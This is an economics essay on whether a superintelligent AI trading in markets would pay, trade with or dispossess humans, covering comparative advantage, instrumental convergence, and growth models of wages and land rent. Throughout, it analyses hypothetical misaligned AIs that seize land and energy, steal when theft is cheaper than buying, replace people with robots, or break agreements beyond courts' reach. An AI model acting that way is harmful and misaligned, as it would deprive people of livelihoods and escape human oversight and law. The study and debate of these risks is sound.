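# Would a superintelligent AI trading in markets leave resources for humans?

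## The question and the economics it rests on

A superintelligent AI is a hypothetical machine far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. If such machines bought, sold and invested in the same markets as people, would people still have enough to live on? Some economists, lawyers and technologists think so, arguing that even an AI indifferent to people would profit from hiring them, renting from them and leaving their property alone. Others think the same AI would outbid people for land and energy, take what they own, or replace them with machines that use the same inputs better. Both camps rely on a few ideas from textbook economics and disagree mostly about whether the assumptions behind them would still hold.

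### The terms

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives it as a machine "capable of outperforming the best human brains in practically every field". The term can refer to one system or many. AI agents have not reached that level, but they are improving quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would take. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that this length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold a year before 2024. Most of the tasks used for METR's original measure took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*.

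A misaligned AI is one whose goals give little or no weight to what humans want. Misalignment comes in degrees. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein imagine a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent, which the owner would gladly swap for one at 80 percent. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson treats a misaligned AI as one that puts zero weight on human welfare, which is the extreme case. Misalignment requires neither malice nor consciousness, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists the belief that it requires consciousness as a common misconception.

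In a market, owners exchange goods, work or money on terms that both sides accept, so markets depend on property rights. Someone with a property right in a field can use it, keep others off it and sell it, with some assurance that other people will respect the right or that a court will make them. Economists usually take this assurance as given when they study prices. If a trader is stronger than any court, the assurance has to be justified first.

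### Three ways to be provided for

People could receive resources from a market economy full of superintelligent machines as wages, as income from property, or as gifts and leftovers. Writers on both sides sometimes switch between these, which causes a lot of confusion because each depends on different conditions.

For humans to live on wages, somebody, human or machine, must still gain by paying them to work, and the wages must cover their subsistence cost, which is the price of the food, energy, land and other goods that keep a person alive. A job can pay too little to live on, so proving that humans would find work doesn't prove that they could live on their wages.

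Someone who owns a field, a power plant or shares in an AI company can live on the income even if human work is worth nothing, as long as machines and other people respect their ownership and the property stays scarce enough to command a price. People who own nothing get no such income unless a government taxes the owners and passes the money on, which works only if the government can collect the tax. Salib and Goldstein observe that an AI may have reason to trade with humans for their resources alone, whatever human labor is worth, but only until it has acquired them. They conclude that peace through trade lasts in the long run only if human work keeps some value. An owner who leases land instead of selling it could draw an income for longer, though the tenant would always have a reason to stop paying.

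An AI could leave resources for people without trading with them. It might give people things because its goals include their welfare, or it might leave some resources unused because collecting them is not worth the trouble. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, raised the possibility of gifts in his blog exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He imagined someone with unlimited power to specify what an AI does. He argued that this person could not excuse the result by saying that any intelligence pursues its own interests and so the AI will simply be a "Ricardian trading partner", because they could instead have made a device that just gave people things. The phrase recalls David Ricardo, the economist behind the theory of comparative advantage. If nobody managed to specify an AI that well, people would have to hope that it overlooked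 them or found their resources not worth taking. Yudkowsky has elsewhere argued against that hope with an example about the sunlight that falls on Earth.

### The lawyer and the accountant

The case for wages starts from opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative given up by using a resource for one thing. A producer has an absolute advantage in making something if it needs fewer resources than another producer to make it. It has a comparative advantage if it can make the thing at a lower opportunity cost, and a producer that is worse at everything can still have a comparative advantage.

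Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with two professionals. Alice is a lawyer who bills her clients $1,000 an hour. Betty is an accountant who can prepare Alice's tax return in an hour and charges $300 for it. Alice is a tax attorney and could do the return herself in half an hour, so she has the absolute advantage. But that half hour would cost her $500 in billings, so she is $200 better off paying Betty. Betty also gains if her next-best use of the hour is worth less than $300. Any fee between the value of that next-best use and $500 would benefit them both.

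Suppose Alice becomes ten times better at law and her clients pay her $10,000 an hour. Spending half an hour on the return would now cost her $5,000 in lost billing, so she could afford to pay Betty far more than before. If Alice instead stays the same at law but learns to do the return in five minutes, doing it herself costs her about $83, and Betty loses the job at $300. If Alice becomes ten times faster at both and legal work keeps its price, the return takes her three minutes at $10,000 an hour, which is $500 again, so she still saves money by hiring Betty. Whether Alice hires Betty therefore depends on where Alice improves, and her overall superiority, however large, does not settle it.

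This is why some economists think people could still be paid for their work even if machines did everything better. But the example depends on several facts about Alice that an ordinary textbook would leave unstated. She has a fixed number of hours, whereas an AI can run as many copies of itself as the available chips and electricity allow. Keeping Betty alive uses nothing that Alice needs for her legal practice. And Alice cannot force Betty to work for free or take her house.

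### Why almost any goal calls for resources

The standard reason to expect an AI to care about land or energy is that resources help with nearly everything. Omohundro (2008), a computer scientist, described "drives" that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to show unless something counteracted them, including a drive to acquire resources. His running example is a robot built only to play chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of his talk on the paper, lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and says that having more of them helps with almost all goals. The chess robot would seek computing power to search for better moves, and money for chess books and tutors.

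*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) puts the point in the form that most later writers use. Its orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might want only to calculate the digits of pi. Its instrumental convergence thesis adds that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even a modest goal may not limit an AI's use of resources. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recheck the count. Each check is worth less than the last, but if resources cost the AI almost nothing and it has no better use for them, it has no reason to stop.

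Benson-Tilsen and Soares, then working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned this into a theorem. Their universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of what it assigns to each:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there. Resources determine which actions the agent can take. Suppose the agent is indifferent to the region where humans live, can draw resources from it without a net loss, and can use those resources to reach a better outcome elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal plan draws some resources from the human region. If the agent instead cares a little about the human region, so that events there can change its utility by at most Δu, it still draws on the region whenever the improvement elsewhere exceeds Δu.

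The proof is short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say it will look trivial to anyone already persuaded by Omohundro. The theorem covers any way of drawing resources from a region, including buying ore from the people who live there and killing them to dig it up, so it doesn't establish which an agent would choose. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accordingly predict that an agent will trade and cooperate only as long as this yields more than force would. Their claim that an indifferent agent would strip a region of nearly everything comes from a toy example in which regions are strings of bits that the agent can burn for energy, and nobody is there to sell or defend them.

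*Instrumental Convergence?*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, challenges the premise that an AI would seek resources. Gallow uses decision theory to analyze an agent with randomly selected desires, and concludes that we should consider its choices no more likely than not to promote resource acquisition. The natural reply is that his models include nothing that works like money or computing power, which an agent gathers now to have more choices later. That reply seems right for AIs with long-range plans in an economy where resources are for sale. It is weaker for AIs whose goals are narrow or quickly completed, and nobody knows which kind training will produce.

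The premise, if granted, supports both sides. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, wrote that systems will be motivated to take what others have "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". In Thompson's version, an AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. It can pay the market price or steal. Let V be the zinc's value to the AI, p the price, and c the full cost of stealing, including the effort, the damage, any punishment and the loss of later deals. Buying leaves the AI with V − p and stealing leaves it with V − c, so it buys when p is less than c, whatever the value of V. Wanting the zinc more gives the AI a stronger reason to get it, but not to steal it rather than buy it. The dispute is therefore over what determines p and c.

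### What the dispute turns on

Much depends on whether humans own the AIs or the AIs own themselves. Salib and Goldstein note that AI systems are currently the property of the companies that make them. The systems cannot make enforceable contracts, and their owners may delete them or confiscate anything they earn. If this were still true of superintelligent AIs, the income from their work would belong to people, and the pressing question would be which people. If AIs held property in their own right, humans as a group would have only what they could sell, rent out or tax. In an intermediate case, humans would legally own the AIs but no longer control them.

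The outcome also depends on whether there is one dominant AI or many. Bostrom calls an agent without serious rivals a singleton, and most of his argument about unlimited acquisition concerns that case. He concedes that competition between superintelligences complicates matters in ways nobody fully understands. In their debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The gap widens when early wins make later wins easier or when a resource is easy to seize and defend. It narrows when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when firms need one another's inputs. Hanson found some comfort in history, because the winners in farming and industry gained much smaller leads than the first form of life on Earth, which seems to have wiped out every alternative. Yudkowsky accepted these factors but put most weight on one he added,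 how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself. Having many AIs would not by itself protect people, because the AIs might compete for the land people live on rather than for human customers and workers.

Omohundro pointed out that human societies contain plenty of sociopaths, and that laws and their enforcement usually keep them from doing harm. He wanted machines to have both cooperative goals and a legal structure. Hanson went further and argued that shared law matters more than shared values. But while courts can enforce an ordinary contract, such as a sale of zinc, they could hardly enforce an AI's promise not to overthrow them. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that if an AI broke an agreement not to destroy humanity, there might be nobody left to sue it. Thompson is more hopeful. In his model, the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish the AI, cannot flee to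 a rival, and face an AI that cares little about the future.

The outcome also depends on what economists call the binding input, the one that limits how much work AIs can do. The two obvious candidates are chips and energy. People don't need chips to survive, but they do need energy, which machines can also use. If chips are the binding input, an AI may gain by paying a person to do a task that would otherwise use computing time, and it can pay with goods that take it few resources to produce. If energy is the binding input, Salib and Goldstein argue, the more efficient AI does better to do the work itself, and it has an incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. The binding input could change as factories and power plants are built at different speeds, so people might earn a good living from AIs for some years before the same AIs had an incentive to take their electricity.

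## Trade theory: would an AI pay for human work?

The best-known argument that people would still earn wages in a world of superior machines is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), a blog post by the economist Noah Smith. Smith granted that AI might one day do every job better than any person, but argued that most people could still have well-paid work, much of it similar to the work of 2024. His reason was that AI, unlike people, runs on computing power, or compute. However much compute the world builds, the supply is limited at any moment, so somebody has to choose what to use it for.

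In his example, one gigaflop of compute (a measure of processing speed) can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The AI is five times as productive as the human doctor, but using it as a doctor would give up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine. It makes more sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient, which produces $2,200 in total. Swapping their jobs would produce more only if the human could produce over $1,200 as an engineer in that hour.

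The doctor's patient will pay her no more than the appointment is worth, which is $200. Her pay does not come out of the $2,000. To argue that pay would be high, Smith needed a second claim, that AI would make the customers very rich. He reckoned that if income per head reached $10 million, rich people wouldn't think twice about a $300 haircut or a $2,000 visit to the doctor. This assumes that the customers are people and that the profits from AI flow to them. Smith acknowledged this near the end of the post, where he listed AIs gaining ownership of themselves among his worries.

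Some readers objected that compute would become too cheap for any of this to matter. Smith replied that it would still matter however abundant compute became, because more AI creates more wealth, which increases demand for AI and raises the value of its best uses, so taking compute away from them always costs something. But the cost of using a gigaflop in a clinic is what it would have earned in the best use still waiting for compute, which may be worth far less than the best use of all. Once there is enough compute for all the $2,000 engineering, the next gigaflop goes to something less valuable. If the price of a gigaflop falls to $900, the patient can buy an AI appointment worth $1,000 and come out $100 ahead. The human doctor has to match that, so she can charge at most $100 for an appointment worth $200. If a gigaflop falls to $800, she has to work for nothing.

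Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* reaches the same conclusion, that the lower limit on human wages falls as compute gets cheaper. Wages therefore depend on whether new wealth creates uses for compute faster than factories produce it. Smith gives a reason to expect new uses but doesn't estimate how quickly they would appear. Economists still disagree about the limiting case. In a 2026 podcast, David Deming of Harvard and Tom Cunningham of METR argued over whether comparative advantage would still hold if AI were free and endlessly copied. If compute were free, nobody would give anything up by using it, and the doctor would no longer have a comparative advantage.

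### Smith's 2026 preface

Smith reposted the article in 2026 with a preface. He complained that most people had taken him to promise good jobs for everyone no matter how good AI got. He had said only that this could happen, and that one possible reason was a limit on the total amount of AI that didn't also limit humans, such as a shortage of compute or restrictions on the energy and land that data centers can use. He wrote that the economic danger is less that AI will take all the jobs than that "it'll gobble up all the land and energy". He wanted laws to prevent this, though perhaps not the hard cap on data centers that Senator Bernie Sanders favors.

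Smith's original 2024 argument already contained most of the theory. He wrote that people need energy too, and that if more energy could simply become more compute, it might make economic sense to starve people in order to run more AI. He mentioned the fate of horses after the motor vehicle, and the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. But he left open whether governments would need to step in, because making chips is so hard. He cited Rock's Law, which says that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Since energy prices have not changed much over time, he inferred that something other than energy must be limiting chip production. By 2026 he was asking for legal limits, so his argument is now partly a proposal for regulation, which would work only if AIs or their owners obeyed the law.

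### Hot dogs and buns

Yudkowsky accepts the theorem of comparative advantage but thinks it gives humans no protection from a superintelligence. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he imagines two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. The table gives the hours of labor each country needs.

| | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns | 30 of each, without trade | 30 of each, with trade |
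|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at making both hot dogs and buns. But it gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5, so Sylvania has the comparative advantage in hot dogs. Trading at any rate between those two figures benefits both countries. In Yudkowsky's example, they trade at two buns per hot dog. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each ends up with 30 of both. Freedonia works one hour less than it would without trade, and Sylvania works five hours less.

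He objects that the calculation assumes everyone's labor will continue to exist. It covers only what the Sylvanians should make with their hours, and leaves out the resources needed to keep them alive and who else could use their farms. Suppose Freedonia could send as many extra workers as it liked, as an AI can by copying itself, and that each hour of work occupies a plot of land for an hour. In the 45 hours Sylvanians take to make 45 hot dogs, Freedonians could make 75 on the same land. Freedonia would gain far more from using the land itself than the single hour of work it saves by trading.

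*Comparative advantage and AI*, a post by Simon Lermen, attacks the use of the theorem in debates about AI. A commenter on the post pointed out that the theorem compares trading with leaving the other party alone, not with killing them and taking their things.

### Chips or energy

For example, an AI might want mathematical proofs and need machine parts to keep its hardware running. With one unit of the input that limits its production, it can make either 10 parts or 1,000 proofs, so it gives up 100 proofs for each part it makes. In the time the AI uses that unit, a human makes one part.

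If the AI's output is limited by chips and energy is plentiful, the human uses up nothing the AI is short of. Buying the human's part frees a tenth of a unit of chip time, enough for 100 proofs, so the AI gains if it pays less than 100 proofs are worth. It would do best to pay in food or electricity, which take almost no chip time to provide. As with Alice and Betty, the human could still earn as much if the AI improved equally at both tasks, but not if it improved only at making parts.

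Now suppose energy limits production, and the human needs one unit of it to stay alive. The human makes one part with that unit, while the AI's machines could use it to make 10 parts or 1,000 proofs. Even if the human worked for free, the AI would have nine fewer parts than if it took the unit, so it gains by taking it. A lower wage would not help the human, because the AI's loss comes from the energy used to keep them alive.

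In an intermediate case, the human's work is worth a tenth of a unit of energy to the AI, so the AI gains from supporting the human only if their upkeep takes less than that. If the AI became ten times better at using energy, the limit would fall to a hundredth of a unit. So when energy is the limiting resource, each improvement in the AI's energy efficiency makes it harder for people's work to cover their upkeep.

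*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a blog post, has a similar example with a wider gap. A human needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. The AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The human trades one video for two hamburgers, so the human gets two hamburgers for the energy of one and the AI gets a video for 10 joules. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the human spent. The trade saves the AI 10 joules, while taking the human's energy would gain it 10,000, before subtracting what the AI would use or lose in the theft.

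Salib and Goldstein name two conditions under which trade based on comparative advantage could last however capable AI becomes. Human labor must not compete much for the resource that limits the AI, and the AI must give up a lot when it diverts a unit of that resource. They illustrate this with an AI whose goal is to discover prime numbers. There are infinitely many primes, so the AI always has a use for its chips, and any chip time it spends steering robots around a server room is time not spent on the search. It would rather hire a person to look after the servers, perhaps in exchange for a vaccine formula. An AI with a modest goal might not meet the second condition. Once it had achieved that goal, its chips would be idle and it would have no reason to hire anyone, though it would also have less reason to want anyone's land.

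Trade also requires people to make something that the AI values. Lermen was responding to a web tool by Seb Krier, who works on frontier policy at Google DeepMind. The tool divides work between ten humans and ten AIs, and gives the humans crafts, furniture making and therapy for other humans. Lermen objects that none of this would mean anything to the AI. He also objects to the fixed number of AIs, since companies keep adding hardware to run more. Krier had told Lermen that he did not believe comparative advantage alone would make AI development go well.

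People could still work for one another. Salib and Goldstein point out that if AIs have more valuable things to do than ordinary human jobs, people won't be able to afford AI labor and will hire other people, as they do today. This economy wouldn't need AIs as customers. It would still need land and power, though, so it offers people little safety if the AIs are short of energy.

### Turning upkeep into chips

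Even a shortage of chips may not protect workers for long. Steve Newman, who blogs about AI, asked Smith in a March 2024 email exchange (*Conversation with Noah Smith*) why someone who cared only about material wealth would keep people alive when the same resources could build more AIs. Farmland could hold solar panels, a farm robot could clear the ground for a chip factory, and the electricity that lights homes could power the construction.

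This objection applies even while the supply of chips limits production. Suppose the resources that support one worker for a year could instead build a chip that supplies a tenth of a unit of compute a year for five years. The worker makes one part, and the chip makes one part a year for five years, so the AI does better to build the chip. Human work therefore stays worthwhile only if something prevents the AI from turning people's land, materials and energy into chips at a reasonable cost.

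Smith agreed that the argument needs such an obstacle and said that whether one exists depends on technology. When he brought up Rock's Law, Newman answered that the world would keep building chip factories even as they got more expensive, and would build more of the previous generation if the next one cost too much. Smith accepted this. He compared Newman's scenario to a standard classroom case in which one person is born owning everything and everyone else starves. Economists call even that outcome Pareto optimal, because nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

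By the end, Newman and Smith agreed on most of the economics. If some natural limit stops resources from turning into ever more AIs, people should have plenty of work. A legal limit, such as a cap on electricity for data centers, would have the same effect. Governments could also share the wealth, for instance by nationalizing natural resources and paying everyone a dividend, so people would not need jobs. If none of this happened, a large part of the population could become destitute, though Smith added that AI would first have to replace human skills of every kind. Newman does not expect a serious natural limit. If he is right, the remaining safeguards are political and work only as long as governments can enforce them.

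### The cost of hiring a human

Hiring a worker also takes the employer's time. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, the post that preceded the emails, Newman pointed out that an AI could often finish a job in less time than it takes to explain it to a person, without counting the time spent finding the person and agreeing on a price. A reader replied that AIs would be so valuable elsewhere that ordinary employers could not afford them, however convenient they were. That may be true for human employers, but an AI employer would use the same chips to explain the job as to do it. The AI in the earlier example needs a tenth of a unit of chip time to make a part. If instructing the human and checking the result takes more than that, the AI loses by hiring them even for free, no matter how many proofs it could otherwise produce with the chip time.

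AI may also bring these costs down. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to make searching, communicating and contracting cheaper, but also to create new problems such as congestion and obscure pricing. A superintelligence could leave its dealings with people to a small model that uses little compute. Such costs would probably rule out short, fiddly jobs long before jobs like guarding a remote site, where one briefing might cover a year's work.

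Handing work back and forth between a person and an AI also takes time. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a series of steps in which a person must check the AI's output. If the AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last. Suppose a check takes ten minutes, and a person could do the middle one of three steps by hand in eight. Taken alone, that step should go to the person. But if the AI does the first and third steps, giving the person the middle one takes 28 minutes of human time, eight for the work and 20 for two checks. If the AI does all three, the person spends only ten minutes on a single check. The AI therefore gets the middle step even though the person has the comparative advantage in it, unless doing more steps in a row makes the AI much more likely to fail.

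Demirer and colleagues also find signs of this in present-day use. They combined data on which tasks people give to Anthropic's models with data on the order in which workers do those tasks. The steps that AI performs occur consecutively more often than they would by chance, and among similar steps, AI is more likely to perform those whose neighboring steps it also performs. Their data concern human employers checking fairly unreliable AI. A superintelligence might need no human checks, but it would still lose time whenever it stopped a fast process to wait for a slow worker.

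### Worse work and better workers

Newman's post also raises the problem of quality. Few people would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, or a human delivery driver if AIs were much safer. The same reader answered that human work would be much cheaper. A lower price is enough to make up for work that is merely worth less, as with Smith's $200 appointment, but not for work that destroys something valuable. If one human-made part in twenty fails and each failure ruins equipment worth 30 parts, the expected damage is one and a half parts for every part the human supplies, and the AI should refuse the part even if it is free. This weakens Salib and Goldstein's argument that AIs would pay people handsomely to maintain servers because working chips would be so valuable to them, since an AI would also lose more when a technician dropped a more valuable chip.

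For some services, buyers care that a person did the work. The economist Daniel Susskind, in *What Will Remain for People to Do*, gives the example of chess, which is more popular than ever although no human can beat the best programs. Some people may also want a human to comfort them as they die, or believe that a human judge ought to pass sentence. Susskind doubts that such tastes are unlimited, since few patients would insist on a human diagnosis no matter how good the automated one became. Most of the customers would also be people, who would need an income to pay for these services. Salib and Goldstein think an AI trained on human writing might come to prefer human work for its own sake, but they call this speculative.

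An AI could also make better workers for itself. This would give it a replacement option, meaning it could remove humans and use their land and energy for its own machines. Humans have an advantage because they already exist, whereas someone has to build the robots. Suppose a robot makes ten parts per period with the same upkeep a human needs to make one, and building it uses resources worth 90 parts. The robot makes nine extra parts per period, so it takes ten periods to recover those resources. Until then, people might keep their jobs because replacing them would not yet have produced a net gain. An AI that planned far ahead would start building much sooner than one that cared mostly about the next few periods.

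### Why people don't trade with ants

Many people who doubt that an AI would trade with humans point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, argued that ants could do a lot of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, driving away other insects or checking for leaks behind walls, so something else prevents the trade.

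She estimated that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, so $5 a day might be enough to hire them. Human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. Based on how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she estimated that a colony could clear about 70 grams a day, more than the 50 grams of crumbs she guessed fall on the floor of a small cafeteria. She argues that people don't hire ants because they can't tell ants what to do or offer them payment, and because ants may lack the memory to keep a bargain. Unlike humans and ants, humans and AIs can talk to each other.

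Grace acknowledged that the argument has limits, because ants can do things that people cannot, whereas humans may at some point have no abilities that AIs lack. She still thought people were more likely to keep a range of niche uses for a while than to become useless as soon as AI became powerful.

In the discussion under Lermen's post, one critic doubted that language is the real barrier. The critic argued that ants could not understand a request to find out whether a country is building submarines, and that people might be equally unable to understand what a superintelligence wanted from them. The critic added that humans cannot build ants or reliable robots that small, whereas a superintelligence could build something better than a human. The first point seems weak, because simple jobs need only simple instructions. The second is the replacement option again, which the AI would still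 have even if humans could talk to it.

Another commenter defended Grace's view using mosquitoes as an example. People would gladly supply them with stored animal blood if they stopped biting humans, and both species would benefit, but the deal fails because people can't negotiate with mosquitoes. Others replied that humans may soon be able to wipe mosquitoes out, and might do so even if a deal were possible. The defender answered that eradication is difficult and harms the environment, so anyone who expects people to choose it over trade must explain why technology would lower the cost of killing mosquitoes faster than the cost of supplying blood. A critic said the two cases differ because humans occupy land and use energy that an AI could use itself. The AI would bear the cost of removing humans only once but could use those resources from then on.

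Grace shows that weakness alone need not prevent trade. But ants are an easy case, because by her figures $5 a day feeds a million of them, and almost any useful service would cover that. She also suggests that ants could leave our houses when asked, so that we wouldn't need to kill them. An AI might make people a similar offer for leaving land it wanted, and they could be better off accepting than refusing and still have nowhere to live.

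### A job that does not pay for food

Matthew Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Epoch AI, 2025) points out that anyone can find work by accepting a low enough wage, but nothing in the theorem stops that wage from falling below the price of food. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace human workers in every task. Based on a wider argument about scarce land and energy, Barnett guesses that there is about a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Susskind agrees that some tasks should remain for people, because it is wasteful to leave them idle, and he also finds no economic law that makes those tasks well paid.

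How low a worker must go depends on the cost of the machine alternative. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) describes a firm that can either hire a person for an hour-long task or use AI and pay someone to check and correct the result. If C is the cost of the compute, w the hourly wage and v the hours of checking, the firm uses AI whenever

C + wv ≤ w

A person therefore keeps the task only at a wage below C/(1 − v). If the compute costs $6 and checking takes a quarter of an hour, that limit is $8. If the price of compute falls by 90%, the limit falls to 80 cents. The limit also falls if the work needs less checking.

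In the parts example, the AI would pay at most 100 proofs for a part, and less if many people competed to supply it. If food, shelter and heat cost the equivalent of five proofs, workers could accept far less than 100 and still cover them. If they cost 150, even the highest wage the AI would pay is too low to live on. A falling wage does no harm if the things people need get cheaper faster, and AI could well make medicine and clothing very cheap. Food and shelter are harder to make cheap because they take land and energy, which AIs may also be bidding for.

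## Growth models: wages, capital income and the price of land and energy

In the trade examples, one machine deals with one person and most prices don't change. An economy with billions of AI workers would change the price of almost everything, including food, land and human work. Economists study this with growth models, in which the number of machines rises and wages, profits and rents adjust. Their forecasts for human wages range from steady growth to collapse, mostly because they make different assumptions about which inputs stay scarce.

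### Wages tied to the price of compute

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that a finite amount of compute can do any work a person does, including physical and social work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. If replacing one unit of human work takes α units of compute, then L units of human work and Q units of compute together do L + Q/α units of that work.

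He classes work as either bottleneck or supplementary. Work is a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing unless more of it gets done or its price rises without limit. His candidates include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and national security. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays modest. He suggests literature, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics.

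In the long run, machines do some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose, as in an example from Restrepo's slides, that AIs made all the bread and people made all the wine. As compute grew, bread output would rise while wine output stayed limited to what people could produce. Wine would eventually become so valuable that using some compute to make it would be profitable. This is compatible with Ricardo's theory, which requires only one of two trading partners to specialize. When one partner is far larger, it makes both goods and its costs set their prices.

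From then on, an hour of human work is worth the compute it saves. If all work is a bottleneck, total output is

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the AIs' compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Suppose H is one unit. With 10 units of AI compute, the economy produces 11A and people earn A, or 9% of the total. With 1,000 units it produces 1,001A and people still earn A, which is now 0.1%. Their wage has stayed put while the labor share has almost vanished, and the owners of compute receive the rest.

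This limit also applies to people in supplementary jobs. A hotel might keep its human staff forever, but only at a wage below the cost of the compute that would replace them. As with Alice and Betty, better algorithms leave the wage unchanged if they help equally with every kind of work, and lower it if they help only with the work people do. When Restrepo adds AIs that do science, a technology term multiplies the whole formula, so wages rise as science advances, although the labor share still goes to zero.

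Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because a representative group of them could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. A competitive economy already arranges production as efficiently as possible, so this move could not raise output. These workers must therefore contribute at least as much where they are as they would in that zone.

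The argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and Restrepo acknowledges that it would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both. In *Discussion*, a comment on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that his results hold only if AI can replace materials, space and energy as well as labor, and they consider the gains to workers "much less assured".

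### Better off than when?

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, start from similar assumptions and find that wages collapse. They break human work into tiny tasks and rank these by the compute a machine needs to do them. At any moment, machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of compute, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the others.

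The table applies their formula to an economy with one unit of labor, four units of capital and tasks that are fairly poor substitutes for one another (an elasticity of substitution of one half).

| Share of tasks machines can do | Total output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 |

In Korinek and Suh's model, automation helps workers at first, because machines take over some tasks while people concentrate on the ones only they can do. With four units of capital, the remaining tasks no longer keep everybody busy by the time machines can do 80% of all tasks. Some people then have to compete with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns. With nine units of capital, this happens at 90%. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation.

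The wage is the same under full automation as with no automation (the first and last rows), and well below the wage in between. This explains most of the apparent conflict with Restrepo, who compares a fully automated economy with one that has no compute, while Korinek and Suh compare it with a partly automated economy like the present one. People could therefore be no worse off than in a world without computers and still be far poorer than they are now. Thompson and colleagues likewise say it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

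Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the first, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period and never finish, so wages rise forever at roughly the pace of the past century. In two others, machines can do everything within 20 years or within five. Output then grows up to ten times as fast, and wages collapse as machines take over the last tasks. In the fourth, a burst of automation depresses wages, but a long tail of difficult tasks remains, and wages recover once enough capital has accumulated. The outcome therefore depends on whether some work still requires humans. With a superintelligence, that is hard to believe unless law or custom reserves the work for people.

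### A thousand times as many workers on the same land

Korinek and Suh also add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals. It slows growth and makes the outlook for wages worse. A simple formula shows how. Suppose that

output = workers^0.65 × land^0.35

and that AI workers are perfect substitutes for human ones. If the number of workers rises a thousandfold while the amount of land stays the same, output rises about 89-fold. The wage falls by about 91%, because each worker has a thousandth as much land to work with, and the rent on each acre rises 89-fold.

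Better technology could make up for the lost wages if it multiplied output by about 11 for the same workers and land. If the AI workforce grew by 50% a year, technology would have to improve by about 15% a year to keep wages level. However much it improved, a day's pay would still rent only a thousandth of the land it used to, because better technology raises rents by the same proportion as wages. Technology would help with this only if it let people live on less land, for example through higher crop yields or taller buildings.

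A landowner who used to earn $65 a day from work and $35 from land would now earn about $6 from work and $3,120 from land. Restrepo relies on this effect when he argues in a footnote that wages and land income together would still rise because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of the average person, but someone with no land would have only the $6.

Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, uses a formula of this kind to argue that wages could fall below subsistence. If someone could copy the Earth, with all its people, tools and fields, the two planets would produce twice as much as one and wages would stay the same. Investors can add workers and machines but can't add another Earth, so beyond some point each addition raises output by less. For most of history this kept people poor, because populations grew faster than farming improved. Barnett thinks ordinary capital could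 be the scarce input in the short run. The world's compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railroad network would be a huge job.

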